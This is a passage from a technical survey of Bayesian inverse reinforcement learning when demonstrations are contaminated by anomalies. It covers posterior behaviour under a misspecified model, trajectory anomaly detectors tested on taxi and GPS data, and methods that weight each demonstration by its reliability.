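The posterior can be spread out because there are few demonstrations, or because several rewards predict the same behaviour. More data removes only the first kind of spread. Two rewards that differ by potential shaping, for example, predict the same choices, so data can't change their relative probabilities from those in the prior. The true reward still loses probability as contaminated recordings accumulate, because it predicts fewer tunnel trips than they contain. The posterior may end up spread over many rewards that are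 all wrong in the same way.

### Averaging over reliability

Bayesian inference also makes it easy to add unknowns. If z stands for how reliable the demonstrator is, the program can average over its possible values:

P(D | R) = Σ_z P(D | R, z) · P(z)

Researchers have done this in several ways. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* gives β a prior distribution, and *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) puts a prior on how close to optimal the demonstrated policy is. Bajgar and colleagues also mention models in which the demonstrator behaves rationally except for rare deviations. Each requires only a different likelihood.

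Treating β as a single unknown for the whole dataset does little to correct for contamination. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a model closely related to Boltzmann, a wrong β only rescales the reward. But contamination can shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, and no single β can correct both.

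Modeling the contamination itself is more useful. If the program is told that 10% of decisions are contaminated and always show the worse action, it can correct the observed 79.3% share of the better action and recover the true gap of 2. If it is told only that the contamination rate is between 0 and 20%, the same share is consistent with any gap from 1.34 to about 4.7. More observations of this one choice can't narrow that range. The program needs several decisions by the same driver, because an unreliable driver's errors tend to occur together. Methods that infer a reliability weight for each demonstration use this pattern.

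A non-Bayesian program could fit the same contamination model by maximum likelihood. Averaging over possible contamination rates, instead of using a single best guess, lets the inferred reward reflect uncertainty about the rate.

### How the tolerance disappears with more data

Consider the two-action example again, with β = 1, a true gap of 2 and 10% contamination that the program ignores. With a flat prior and a typical dataset, the posterior for the gap is roughly a normal distribution around 1.34. Its 95% interval is

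1.34 ± 1.96 / √(n × 0.793 × 0.207)

where n is the number of observed decisions and 0.793 is the share that show the better action. With 20 decisions, the interval is 1.34 ± 1.1. It contains the true gap of 2, so the program would be right to report that it doesn't know the gap very well. With 2,000 decisions, the interval is 1.34 ± 0.11, and the true gap is far outside it.

A gap of 1.34 is about twice as probable as the true gap of 2 after 20 decisions, about 500 times as probable after 200, and about 10²⁷ times as probable after 2,000.

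The same calculation shows how many observations the tolerance lasts for at other contamination rates:

| Contamination | Gap the posterior settles on | Decisions after which the 95% interval typically excludes the true gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.92 | about 5,200 |
| 5% | 1.63 | about 210 |
| 10% | 1.34 | about 54 |
| 20% | 0.87 | about 14 |

At the number of decisions in the last column, about half of all datasets would give an interval that excludes the true value. The figure for 20% contamination is rough, because the posterior isn't very close to normal after only 14 decisions. For small contamination rates, the number of decisions is inversely proportional to the square of the rate, so halving the rate makes the number about four times as large.

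Whether Bayesian inference tolerates 5% contamination therefore depends on the amount of data. The true gap lies inside the interval after a hundred decisions but outside it after ten thousand. The inferred gap of 1.63 might still be good enough for planning, but the interval around it will be far too narrow.

### Why the posterior settles on a wrong reward

The example follows from a general result about Bayesian inference with a wrong model. Let P₀ be the real distribution of the data and P_R the distribution that the model predicts for reward R. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch between them:

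K(R) = E₀[log P₀(x) − log P_R(x)]

K(R) is the average amount, per observation, by which the log-probability of the data under the real distribution exceeds its log-probability under the model with reward R. After n independent observations, the odds of reward R₁ over reward R₂ grow roughly like exp(n[K(R₂) − K(R₁)]), so with enough observations any fixed difference in K outweighs any fixed prior odds.

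In the two-action example, K is about 0.031 for the true gap of 2 and zero for the wrong gap of 1.34. This difference hardly matters over 20 observations, but over 2,000 it adds up to 62 on the log scale. The wrong gap fits the contaminated data perfectly, so checking the model's fit to this one choice cannot reveal the contamination. When the same reward weights apply to many different choices, usually no reward fits all of them exactly, and the posterior concentrates on the one with the smallest K.

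*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that the posterior becomes confined to a particular set of parameter values, which may contain more than one point. It also gave an example where the posterior never settles into a fixed distribution over that set. This matters for IRL because many rewards can fit the behaviour equally well. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the theory to much more flexible models, and showed that the posterior concentrates near the points where K is smallest among those the prior allows. A more flexible reward function therefore doesn't solve the problem if the assumed link from reward to behaviour is still wrong.

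Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that, when the model is smooth and has a single best-fitting value, the posterior becomes approximately normal around the maximum likelihood estimate as the amount of data grows. The prior has no effect in the limit, provided it is continuous and positive near the best-fitting value. They also showed that the posterior can have the wrong width, so a 95% interval may contain even the best-fitting value more than 95% of the time, or much less.

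Anomalies that affect whole trips can cause this. Suppose the 2,000 decisions come from 100 trips with 20 decisions each, and on average 10% of trips contain only wrong decisions. The program still reports an interval of ±0.11, because it treats all 2,000 decisions as independent. But the result depends heavily on how many of the 100 trips are bad, so an accurate interval would be about ±0.33. The reported interval contains 1.34 only about half the time. Statisticians can correct the width by estimating the variability from the data, but the corrected interval would still be centred on the wrong gap.

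Some statisticians raise the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less. At a power of 0.1, the interval in the example would typically exclude the true gap after about 540 independent decisions instead of 54. This delays the false certainty but doesn't remove the error. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) gives conditions under which such a posterior also approaches a normal distribution around the best-fitting value. Posteriors built on robust losses change the best-fitting value.

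Villin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a non-Bayesian estimator. They assume that the demonstrator pursues a slightly mistaken version of the true reward, and find that no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias. The learned policy's loss levels off at about the demonstrator's own loss.

### The posterior mean and the most probable reward

A planner usually needs a single reward function, and Ramachandran and Amir recommend using the posterior mean. The expected return of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals the policy's expected return under the mean reward. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected return over the posterior. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on the same fact, and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement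 Learning* (2025) also plans with the expected reward.

Choi and Kim argue for using the most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, instead of the posterior mean. The mean averages over all possible rewards, including many that conflict with the demonstrations. Each of these has a low probability, but together they can pull the mean so far that its optimal policy also conflicts with the demonstrations.

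The example has five states in a row, with a true reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The other always returns to the left end. The optimal policy is always to try to move right, and the demonstrations show this action in every state. The program is given the three middle rewards and has to infer the two at the ends. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward takes the wrong action at the left end and stays there. With a uniform prior, it takes the wrong action in two states. The policy that is optimal for the most probable reward is correct with both priors.

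In Choi and Kim's larger experiments, the most probable reward also did better than the posterior mean, though less uniformly than they suggest. In a simulated car race, a demonstrator who liked speed reached the goal in about 20 steps. The policy for the most probable reward took 25, and the one for the posterior mean took 33. In grid environments, they report that the most probable reward was consistently better, which is true of their results with the correct Gaussian prior. With a uniform prior, the most probable reward led to a better policy in three of the four settings where they ran both methods, but its weights were further from the true ones in all four.

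These results don't contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, because the theorem is about the average over all the rewards that are possible under the posterior, while each of Choi and Kim's tests has one true reward. The theorem also assumes that the posterior is correct, which it isn't when the program doesn't account for anomalies.

Choi and Kim's argument is weaker when the demonstrations contain anomalies. In the five-state example, every recorded action is optimal, so a reward that reproduces the demonstrations also produces the right behaviour. If some recorded actions are mistakes, a reward that reproduces the demonstrations faithfully may be worse than one that doesn't.

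With plenty of data and a single-peaked posterior, it hardly matters whether the estimate is the most probable value or the mean. In the two-action example with a flat prior, if 16 out of 20 decisions show the better action, the most probable gap is 1.39 and the mean is 1.48. If 1,586 out of 2,000 do, both round to 1.34 and they differ by less than 0.001, though both are still below the true gap of 2.

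The choice between the most probable reward and the mean reward matters more if the program allows for anomalies but has too little data to identify the unreliable drivers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the drivers who use the bridge are the reliable ones and it saves a minute, and a 40% chance that the drivers who avoid it are reliable and it adds ten minutes. A planner that uses the most probable reward takes the bridge, while one that uses the mean avoids it because the bridge adds 3.4 minutes on average.

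## Scoring demonstrations to find the anomalies among them

A planner that learns from drivers would benefit from knowing which ones are unreliable. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods treat all demonstrations as equally reliable, as Zheng, Liu and Ni point out in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*. One alternative is to learn a reward from the whole dataset, score each demonstration by it, and treat the lowest-scoring ones as possible anomalies. But any anomalies in the dataset also influence the reward used to score them.

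In *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh and Iyengar (2019) were, to their knowledge, the first to detect anomalies this way. They wanted to notice when someone behaves out of character, but the same scores could also be used to clean a dataset.

### A reward network with ten heads

Oh and Iyengar represent the reward with a neural network that takes as input a person's position, the starting point of the trip, the time since departure and the current velocity. After two shared layers, the network splits into ten output heads, each of which estimates the reward separately.

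The heads differ because each learns from its own bootstrap sample, a dataset of the original size drawn at random with replacement from the recorded trips. Some trips therefore appear several times in a sample, and about 37% don't appear at all. The heads tend to disagree where the data contain little information about the reward. The spread of their estimates is a substitute for a posterior, which would take far longer to compute for a neural network.

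The learning rule is a version of maximum entropy IRL. That method needs a sum over all possible trips, which is impractical when positions are continuous, so the program estimates the sum from trips that it generates itself. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick one of the ten heads at random.
2. Generate trips with the current policy, and add them to a pool of background trips from earlier rounds.
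3. Update the head so that recorded trips earn more reward and background trips earn less.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning under the updated reward.

The update in step 3 follows the gradient

(1/M) Σᵢ ∇R(τᵢ) − (1/W) Σⱼ wⱼ ∇R(τⱼ) + ∇log p(θ), with wⱼ = exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

The first sum runs over the M recorded trips and the second over the background trips. R(τ) is a trip's total reward, q(τⱼ) is the probability with which the policy generated trip j, and W is the sum of the weights wⱼ. The weights are needed because a half-trained policy doesn't generate trips in the proportions that the reward predicts. The last term comes from a Gaussian prior on the network's parameters θ and pulls them towards zero.

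### The normality score

After training, the program gives each observed step a normality score:

n(s, a) = (r̄(s, a) − m) / d

Here r̄(s, a) is the average of the ten heads' estimates, and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all observations. A person with regular habits has a small d, so even a modest drop in reward stands out. A trip's score is the average of the scores of its steps. Oh and Iyengar set the alarm threshold at −2.

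Step scores can show where an anomaly begins and ends. On one recorded trip, the score dropped during an unusual detour and recovered on the way back. The average for a whole trip can hide such a detour. If 10 steps out of 100 score −5 and the rest score 0, the average is only −0.5.

The program applies a second threshold to the standard deviation of the ten estimates. It raises an alarm only if the standard deviation is at most 1.5, which means that the heads roughly agree. Oh and Iyengar suggest this second threshold for applications where false alarms have serious consequences.

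### Tests on GPS trajectories

Neither of Oh and Iyengar's two datasets came with labelled anomalies, so they defined their own. One of the datasets, GeoLife, contains more than 17,000 trajectories from 182 people. Oh and Iyengar learned a separate reward for each of the ten people with the most recordings. For anomalies, they mostly used other people's trips, added after training, plus some odd trips that they labelled by hand. In separate tests, anomalies made up 5% and 10% of the test data.

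The second dataset contains over a million trips by 442 taxi drivers in Porto. Oh and Iyengar learned one reward for all of them. They defined trips of more than 50 minutes as anomalous and cut off the ends of these trips so that a detector could not recognise them by length.

They compared their method with four others. Local outlier factor flags points in sparse regions, and a one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the data. The other two are autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reconstruct normal trips but reconstruct unusual ones badly. One uses LSTM, a network design for sequences.

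Each cell in the table gives precision / recall / F1. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of anomalies found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Method | GeoLife, 5% anomalies | GeoLife, 10% anomalies | Porto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.083 / 0.62 / 0.146 | 0.154 / 0.61 / 0.245 | 0.478 / 0.483 / 0.481 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.079 / 0.57 / 0.139 | 0.168 / 0.62 / 0.263 | 0.474 / 0.491 / 0.482 |
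| Feed-forward autoencoder | 0.099 / 0.65 / 0.171 | 0.173 / 0.66 / 0.274 | 0.873 / 0.521 / 0.652 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.112 / 0.69 / 0.192 | 0.199 / 0.72 / 0.312 | 0.871 / 0.555 / 0.678 |
| IRL, first threshold only | 0.158 / 0.81 / 0.264 | 0.314 / 0.85 / 0.458 | 0.924 / 0.566 / 0.702 |
| IRL, both thresholds | 0.178 / 0.81 / 0.292 | 0.353 / 0.84 / 0.495 | 0.936 / 0.534 / 0.680 |

IRL had the highest F1 in all three tests, but at 5% anomalies its best precision was 0.178, so about four in five alarms were false. Among 200 trips with ten anomalies, the detector would find eight anomalies and also flag about 37 normal trips, a fifth of all the normal ones. Only about 2% of normal trips would score below −2 if their scores followed a bell curve, so real people evidently make many trips that look odd compared with their usual ones.

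The second threshold helped a little on GeoLife. In the same example, it would reduce false alarms from about 43 to 37 without missing any more anomalies. On Porto, it lowered recall more than it raised precision, and almost all of the lead over the LSTM autoencoder disappeared.

The kinds of anomaly also limit what the tests can show. Another person's trip may pass through districts the target person never visits, so its location alone can reveal that it is an anomaly. A long taxi ride across Porto may still be good driving. Neither test shows much about whether a method can detect a beginner's clumsy route through familiar streets.

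In reward learning, a false alarm means losing a normal demonstration. At the GeoLife rates, discarding every flagged trip would reduce contamination from 5% to about 1.2%, but it would also remove a fifth of the normal trips. That might be acceptable with plenty of data. However, the discarded normal trips would be the least typical ones, so people would seem more consistent than they are. The 1.2% estimate also assumes that the detector works as well on anomalies it has trained on as on new ones, which is doubtful.

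### Anomalies in the training data

Oh and Iyengar say that their method can be trained on data with a small share of anomalies because it is Bayesian. None of their experiments tests this. They injected anomalies only after training, so the rates of 5% and 10% describe the test data. A few odd trips may have remained in the training data, but Oh and Iyengar did not vary or report the number.

The bootstrap doesn't provide this protection either. If 15 out of 300 recorded trips are anomalous, a bootstrap sample contains 15 anomalous trips on average, and usually between 8 and 22. The chance that it contains none is about two in ten million. All ten heads therefore learn from contaminated data, which biases them in the same direction. Averaging the heads reduces the effect of their random differences but doesn't remove the shared bias.

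If the same anomaly occurs often, every head therefore learns from it, and they may all agree on a reward that is too high. An anomaly that occurs only once is missing from about 37% of the samples, so the heads that trained on it may rate it higher than the others do. If the heads disagree enough, the second threshold cancels the alarm.

The finite penalty for bad behaviour and the prior provide some tolerance of anomalies, but neither identifies them or removes their influence. Oh and Iyengar also suggest updating the reward continually as new trips arrive, which would make a recurring anomaly look more normal over time.

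*Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2026) mentions bootstrap methods adapted to contaminated data, which draw potentially harmful cases less often. These methods still need a reliable way to identify those cases.

### Masking and swamping

Masking happens when anomalies distort a fit so much that they no longer stand out from it. Swamping happens when the distorted fit makes normal data look anomalous. Both can occur in the same dataset.

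Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give an example of masking. Someone measures a length five times and gets 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28, but records the fourth value as 63.1. This error raises the mean to 17.65 and the standard deviation to 25.41. The wrong value is then only 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, so a rule that flags values more than 2.5 standard deviations away misses it. Its score is over 1,000 when the median replaces the mean and a median-based measure of spread replaces the standard deviation.

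The normality score also uses a mean and a standard deviation. If both come from the dataset that the program is cleaning, at most 20% of observations can score −2 or lower, by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, whatever the data look like. If 30% of observations are equally bad, none of them can score below −1.53, so the filter misses them all.

Much less contamination can be enough to prevent an alarm. In the two-action example with β = 1 and a true gap of 2, normal demonstrators choose the worse action 11.9% of the time, and that action's normality score is −2.72. If 10% of the data always show the worse action, that action's share rises to 20.7% and its score rises to −1.96, which no longer triggers an alarm.

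Replacing the mean and standard deviation with medians would solve only part of the problem, because the anomalies also change the learned reward. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026) describes this effect in IQ-Learn, which recovers a reward from learned action values. When mostly safe demonstrations include some from hostile drivers, the reward partly reflects their intent, and the learned policy collides more often than a safe driver would. A detector that used this reward would score the hostile trips as less anomalous than they are.

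Centofanti and colleagues simulated a regression with 200 cases, 20 of them outliers. Ordinary least squares missed several outliers (masking) and flagged many normal cases (swamping). Their robust method flagged all 20 outliers and hardly any normal cases. The same errors could occur with driving data. If many of a taxi driver's recorded trips are really a colleague's motorway runs, the learned reward overrates motorways, and the driver's own trips through side streets score badly.

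The scores from a single fit don't show whether masking or swamping has occurred. One way to check for masking is to plant known bad trips in the training data, refit, and see whether they still score badly. To check for swamping, a person can review some of the flagged trips and count how many are normal. Oh and Iyengar planted bad trips only in the test data, which can't reveal masking because those trips never influence the fit.

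### Refitting without the suspects

Removing suspected anomalies and refitting the model gives further evidence. *Outliagnostics* (2019) defines one point as masking a second if the second looks anomalous only after the first is removed, and as swamping it if the second stops looking anomalous after that removal.

If the program finds and removes all the anomalies that matter, an ordinary fit to the remaining data is robust, as Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008) note in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*. Finding them is hard, especially when they resemble each other. Deleting one of 30 similar trips barely changes the reward, because the other 29 still support it. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) tested a method that deletes one point at a time. The method missed many influential points in simulations with strong masking, and sometimes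 flagged nearly all the harmless points in simulations with strong swamping.

Testing several suspected anomalies together can cause swamping, where normal points are wrongly flagged. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) found that swamping was pervasive in tests on whole blocks of suspects, even with only one large outlier, because that outlier made the rest of its block look anomalous. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) instead takes a stepwise approach to masking.

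Repeated refitting makes the fit worse if the first fit is bad enough. Suppose 300 of 1,000 trips are anomalous and similar to each other. If masking and swamping lead the program to discard 100 normal trips, contamination rises from 30% to 33%, and the next fit is worse.

Deleting too many demonstrations can also distort the estimate. The Boltzmann model infers the size of a reward gap from how often people make the mistake, so the data must include ordinary mistakes. In the two-action example with 10% contamination, about half of the bad decisions are mistakes by normal demonstrators. If the program deletes every bad decision, only the better action remains, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap, whose true value is 2, goes from 1.34 to infinity.

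Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend fitting the majority of the data with a robust method, then flagging points far from that fit. They also warn against deleting flagged points automatically, since an outlier may be a correct observation from a different population. For instance, a taxi driver's school run is an anomaly only if the aim is to learn how taxi drivers choose routes for passengers.

### Later detectors

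In *Outlier-robust inverse reinforcement learning and reward-based detection of anomalous driving behaviors*, Li, Shehab and colleagues (2022) learned a common reward for most drivers and identified the outliers at the same time.

In *OIL-AD*, Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024) avoid the contamination problem by training only on normal trajectories. They object that IRL detectors often need a known model of the environment or the chance to interact with it. Their detector learns to imitate the recorded actions and treats the network's raw output for each action as that action's value. It then measures how far the values of the chosen actions fall below those of the best actions, and whether the estimated value of the state tends to rise over the trajectory.

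With simulated detours as the anomalies, OIL-AD reached an F1 of 0.804 on taxi trips in Chengdu but only 0.396 on ships off the Australian coast. Normal journeys varied much more among the ships, which had many destinations and could cross open water, than among the taxis, which had three destinations and had to follow roads. *Rarity-Gated Context Conditioning for Offline Imitation Learning-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) builds on OIL-AD and accounts for how rare a ship's circumstances are.

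Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025) presented TRAP, the most recent IRL detector with detailed results, in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To learn a reward, they add varying amounts of noise to a skilled driving program and train the reward to rank less noisy trajectories higher. They then train a classifier on the observations, actions and estimated rewards to predict whether a trajectory will end in a crash or off the road. They cut off the ends of trajectories so that the classifier has to rely on early signs. Training the classifier requires a label for every crash, though not for other kinds of anomaly.

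Bastola and colleagues tested TRAP on more than 14,000 simulated trajectories. They used fixed rules to label zigzagging, sudden braking, sudden turns, frequent lane changes and tailgating as anomalous. TRAP had a precision of 0.754, a recall of 0.902 and an F1 of 0.822. The next best method, which isolates unusual points by randomly splitting the data, had an F1 of 0.688.

These figures look far better than Oh and Iyengar's 0.292 on GeoLife, but TRAP's scores imply that about 44% of its test trajectories were anomalous. Precision depends heavily on that rate, because when anomalies are rarer, there are more normal trips to flag by mistake. The last column below shows what precision would be at 5% anomalies if recall and the share of normal trips flagged stayed the same.

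| Detector and test | Recall | Normal trips flagged | Reported precision | Anomalies in test | Precision at 5% anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Iyengar, GeoLife | 81% | 20% | 18% | 5% | 18% |
| OIL-AD, taxi detours | 84% | 4% | 77% | 14% | 52% |
| OIL-AD, ship detours | 64% | 16% | 29% | 9% | 17% |
| TRAP, simulated driving | 90% | 23% | 75% | about 44% | 17% |

The detectors' tests differ too much for us to rank them. But on a dataset with 5% anomalies, TRAP would probably raise about as many false alarms per correct one as Oh and Iyengar's detector did.

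Bastola and colleagues also reran Oh and Iyengar's method on their own data. It got an F1 of 0.411 and a Matthews correlation of −0.491, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so its answers were more often wrong than right. The training trajectories contained anomalies, so severe masking and swamping could have caused this, but so could a mistake in the rerun. Bastola and colleagues searched for the threshold with the highest F1, yet flagging every trajectory would have given an F1 of about 0.61. The rerun is therefore weak evidence against the method.

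Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the effect of contaminated training data. They removed some types of anomaly from the training trajectories and measured F1 again. TRAP's F1 rose from 0.822 to 0.869 without the two most common types, but fell to 0.732 without the two rarest. If contamination were the only influence, removing either pair should have helped. The experiment changed the mix of anomalies as well as their number, so it can't show how much contamination the detector tolerates.

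## Learning how far to trust each demonstration

A program can estimate the reward and each demonstration's reliability at the same time, instead of learning the reward first and looking for anomalies afterwards. The more suspicious a demonstration looks, the less it influences the reward estimate, so nobody has to decide which ones to delete.

### Normal trips and random trips

Suppose that each trip comes either from a normal Boltzmann driver or, with probability ε, from someone who chooses at random at every junction. G in the earlier contamination formula then stands for random choices, and the likelihood of a trip τ is the mixture

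P(τ | R) = (1 − ε) ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, R) + ε ∏ₜ 1/kₜ

Here kₜ is the number of actions available at step t. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the trip is random is the second term divided by the sum.

Take choices between two actions with β = 1, an action gap of 2 and a 10% prior chance that the driver is random. A normal driver picks the worse action 11.9% of the time and a random one 50% of the time. If the program sees a single decision and it is the worse action, the probability that the driver is random is

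0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.119) = 32%

So the driver is still probably normal. With ten decisions, the evidence adds up:

| Worse actions out of ten | Probability that the trip is random |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 54% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 6 | 98% |

Each worse action multiplies the odds that the driver is random by about 4.2, and each better one multiplies them by about 0.57. One decision is therefore usually weak evidence of a driver's reliability, but the decisions from a whole trip can add up to strong evidence. Flagging trips with at least four worse actions would flag 83% of random drivers and 2% of normal ones. Flagging every worse action would flag half of the random driver's decisions and 12% of the normal driver's. A single decision is strong evidence when the chosen action is much worse than the alternative. If the gap is 10 instead of 2,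 one worse action makes it 99.9% likely that the driver is random.

Whole trips also make it possible to estimate the contamination rate ε. In the example, drivers choose the worse action in 15.7% of all decisions, which fits either a gap of 2 with 10% random drivers or a gap of 1.68 with none. If each trip contains two such decisions, both are wrong in 2.5% of trips when mistakes are independent, but in 3.8% when 10% of drivers are random. Under this model, only a gap of 2 and a contamination rate of 10% produce both the 15.7% and the 3.8%.

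The mixture gives each trip a reliability weight without any further assumptions. If rᵢ is the probability that trip i is normal, the gradient that the program follows to improve the reward is

Σᵢ rᵢ ∇ log Pₙ(τᵢ | R)

where Pₙ is the probability of the trip under the normal driver's model. A trip with one mistake in ten keeps 99.7% of its influence, while one with five mistakes keeps about 11%. Ordinary mistakes therefore stay in the data, where the program needs them to judge the size of the gap.

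### A continuous scale of reliability

Zheng and colleagues replace the two types of driver with a continuous scale. They extend Ramachandran and Amir's model with a reliability variable, written ρ here, which multiplies the action values:

P(a | s, R, ρ) = exp(ρQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(ρQ(s, a′))

At ρ = 1, this is the ordinary Boltzmann model. As ρ approaches 0, the program can learn less about the reward from the demonstration.

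Like β, ρ has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward, so that scale has to be fixed. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), which also infers the rationality parameter together with the reward, requires the vector of reward weights to have norm 1. Zheng and colleagues instead cap ρ at 1 and use a prior that favours values close to the cap.

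Zheng and colleagues' basic model gives each action its own ρ, which limits how much large mistakes distort the inferred reward. With the prior described below, a mistake that lowers the reward by 10 has a probability of about 6%, averaged over the possible values of ρ, instead of one in 22,000. But the averaged model still treats every decision as independent. For their grid-world experiment, they gave each trajectory a single ρ, so evidence about ρ accumulates along the trajectory.

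### Why the prior has a long tail

The method is designed for sparse noise, where most demonstrations are close to optimal and a few are very bad. The prior should therefore keep most reliabilities near 1 but allow a few to fall almost to 0. Zheng and colleagues found no standard distribution between 0 and 1 with this shape. They defined ρ = exp(−γ²) and put a Laplace distribution on γ:

P(γ) = (b/2) exp(−b|γ|)

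This distribution has a sharp peak at γ = 0, where ρ = 1, and long tails on both sides, where ρ is close to 0. The parameter b was set to 1.5. A normal distribution with the same height at zero was tested for comparison.

The table gives the prior density of γ at full reliability divided by its density at each of several lower reliabilities. The program chooses a lower reliability for a demonstration only if the demonstration fits better there by more than that factor.

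| Reliability ρ | Laplace prior | Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 3,400 |

The Gaussian prior penalizes small lapses lightly and severe unreliability extremely heavily, which would suit a dataset in which everyone is slightly careless. The Laplace prior penalizes small lapses a little more, but it lets the program dismiss a terrible demonstration with only a moderate penalty. In the earlier example, the most probable reliability for a trip with five worse actions out of ten is about 0.26 under the Laplace prior and 0.43 under the Gaussian prior. The bad trip therefore has more influence under the Gaussian prior.

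### Alternating between reliability and reward

To judge a driver's reliability, the program needs to know the reward, and to learn the reward it needs to know which drivers are reliable. Zheng and colleagues solve this with expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between two sets of unknowns:

1. Start with a guess at the reward.
2. Given the current reward, estimate the distribution of γ for each demonstration, and from it the expected reliability.
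3. Given these reliabilities, re-estimate the reward with PolicyWalk and take the average of the samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reward stops changing.

Step 2 has no exact solution. The Laplace distribution's sharp peak makes it awkward to sample from, so Zheng and colleagues rewrite it as a mixture of infinitely many normal distributions with different variances. The program then alternates between estimating the variance and estimating γ. In their experiments this usually took fewer than ten rounds, with fewer than 80 samples on average. Step 3 uses an approximate bound on the likelihood because the exact average over reliabilities is also intractable.

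In each round, a trip that the current reward explains badly loses influence. The next reward is then fitted less closely to that trip, so it explains the trip even worse, and the trip loses more influence. When the first guess is roughly right, this feedback separates anomalies from normal trips better than a single fit would.

### Grid worlds and Shenzhen taxis

Zheng and colleagues compared their method with the Gaussian variant and with plain Bayesian IRL, which treats every demonstration as fully reliable. They first used simulated grid worlds of various sizes, where the agent must reach an exit at the lowest total cost. Reliability averaged 0.1 for a random 10% of the trajectories and 0.9 for the rest.

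They measured the error in the learned rewards, how well these rewards ranked the actions in each state, and how clearly the reliabilities separated the noisy trajectories from the others. The Laplace version did best on every measure, and plain Bayesian IRL did worst. The Gaussian version also recognised noisy trajectories, but less accurately.

The second experiment used taxi trips from a part of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. Zheng and colleagues selected over 3,000 trajectories and held out 15% for testing. The test trips all had passengers. In the training data, 10% of the trips were anomalous, meaning that the taxi was empty or people had labelled the trip an obvious detour. An empty taxi counts as an anomaly because its driver is looking for a passenger instead of heading for a destination.

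Nobody knows the true cost of each road, so the test was the probability each method gave to the drivers' actual choices on the held-out trips. The Laplace version did clearly better than the other two. For most trips its negative log-likelihood was around 0.04, or an average probability of about 96% for each recorded action. Many of these predictions were probably easy, though, because much of any trip is spent continuing along the same road. The Laplace version was also the best of the three at picking out the empty taxis in training sets from four different days.

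In both experiments, plain Bayesian IRL did worse than the versions that could discount a demonstration. At 10% contamination, tracking uncertainty about the reward evidently did not make up for failing to model the anomalies, which is what the two-action example would suggest.

The experimental setup favours the Laplace version because Zheng and colleagues chose its settings "after careful tuning" but fixed the width of the Gaussian prior by matching the two priors' heights at zero. A wider Gaussian might have done better. On the Shenzhen data, the method was not very sensitive to the Laplace setting, but detection tended to get worse when the prior allowed too little unreliability.

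The simulated noise came from the formula that the method uses to model noise, with a low ρ, so the grid worlds show that the method works when its assumptions are true. The Shenzhen data are a better test, because empty taxis don't choose their turns at random. But the labelled detours were ones that people had already found obvious, and less obvious detours may be harder for the program to detect too.

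Reliability variables also help outside IRL. *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting* (Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei, 2016) raises the likelihood of each observation to a power and infers that power from the data. In one simulation, a network's waiting times averaged 5 normally and 50 during failures. With failures in 25% of the data, an ordinary Bayesian model estimated the normal average at about 18, with little uncertainty. The reweighted model estimated it at 5 and remained accurate with failures in up to 45% of the data.

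The prior matters even more in this approach than in Zheng and colleagues' model. Lowering the power on an improbable observation always improves the fit, so only the prior stops the program from discounting everything. In Zheng and colleagues' model, discounting a good trip worsens the fit, because a random driver would be less likely to make so many good choices.

### Recordings that contain another agent

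Sometimes the demonstrator behaves well, but the recording also contains someone else's behaviour. A single weight for the whole demonstration would then discount the good data along with the bad. Bogert and Doshi (2021), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, instead estimate the source of every observation. They study robots that learn by watching an expert through a camera while other people and objects move around in the scene.

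Each observation has a hidden label, which is either "expert" or one of the other possible sources. The vision system supplies a probability for each label. For example, a patch of blue that is the size of the expert robot's gripper probably is the gripper, while a bigger patch may be a passer-by's shirt. The program then alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current estimate of the expert's policy, sample possible labels, states and actions for the whole recording, and work out the expected feature counts of the expert's trajectory.
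2. Fit a reward to these feature counts with maximum entropy IRL, which gives a new estimate of the policy.

The policy helps to sort the observations, because an observation that would require the expert to do something pointless probably has another source.

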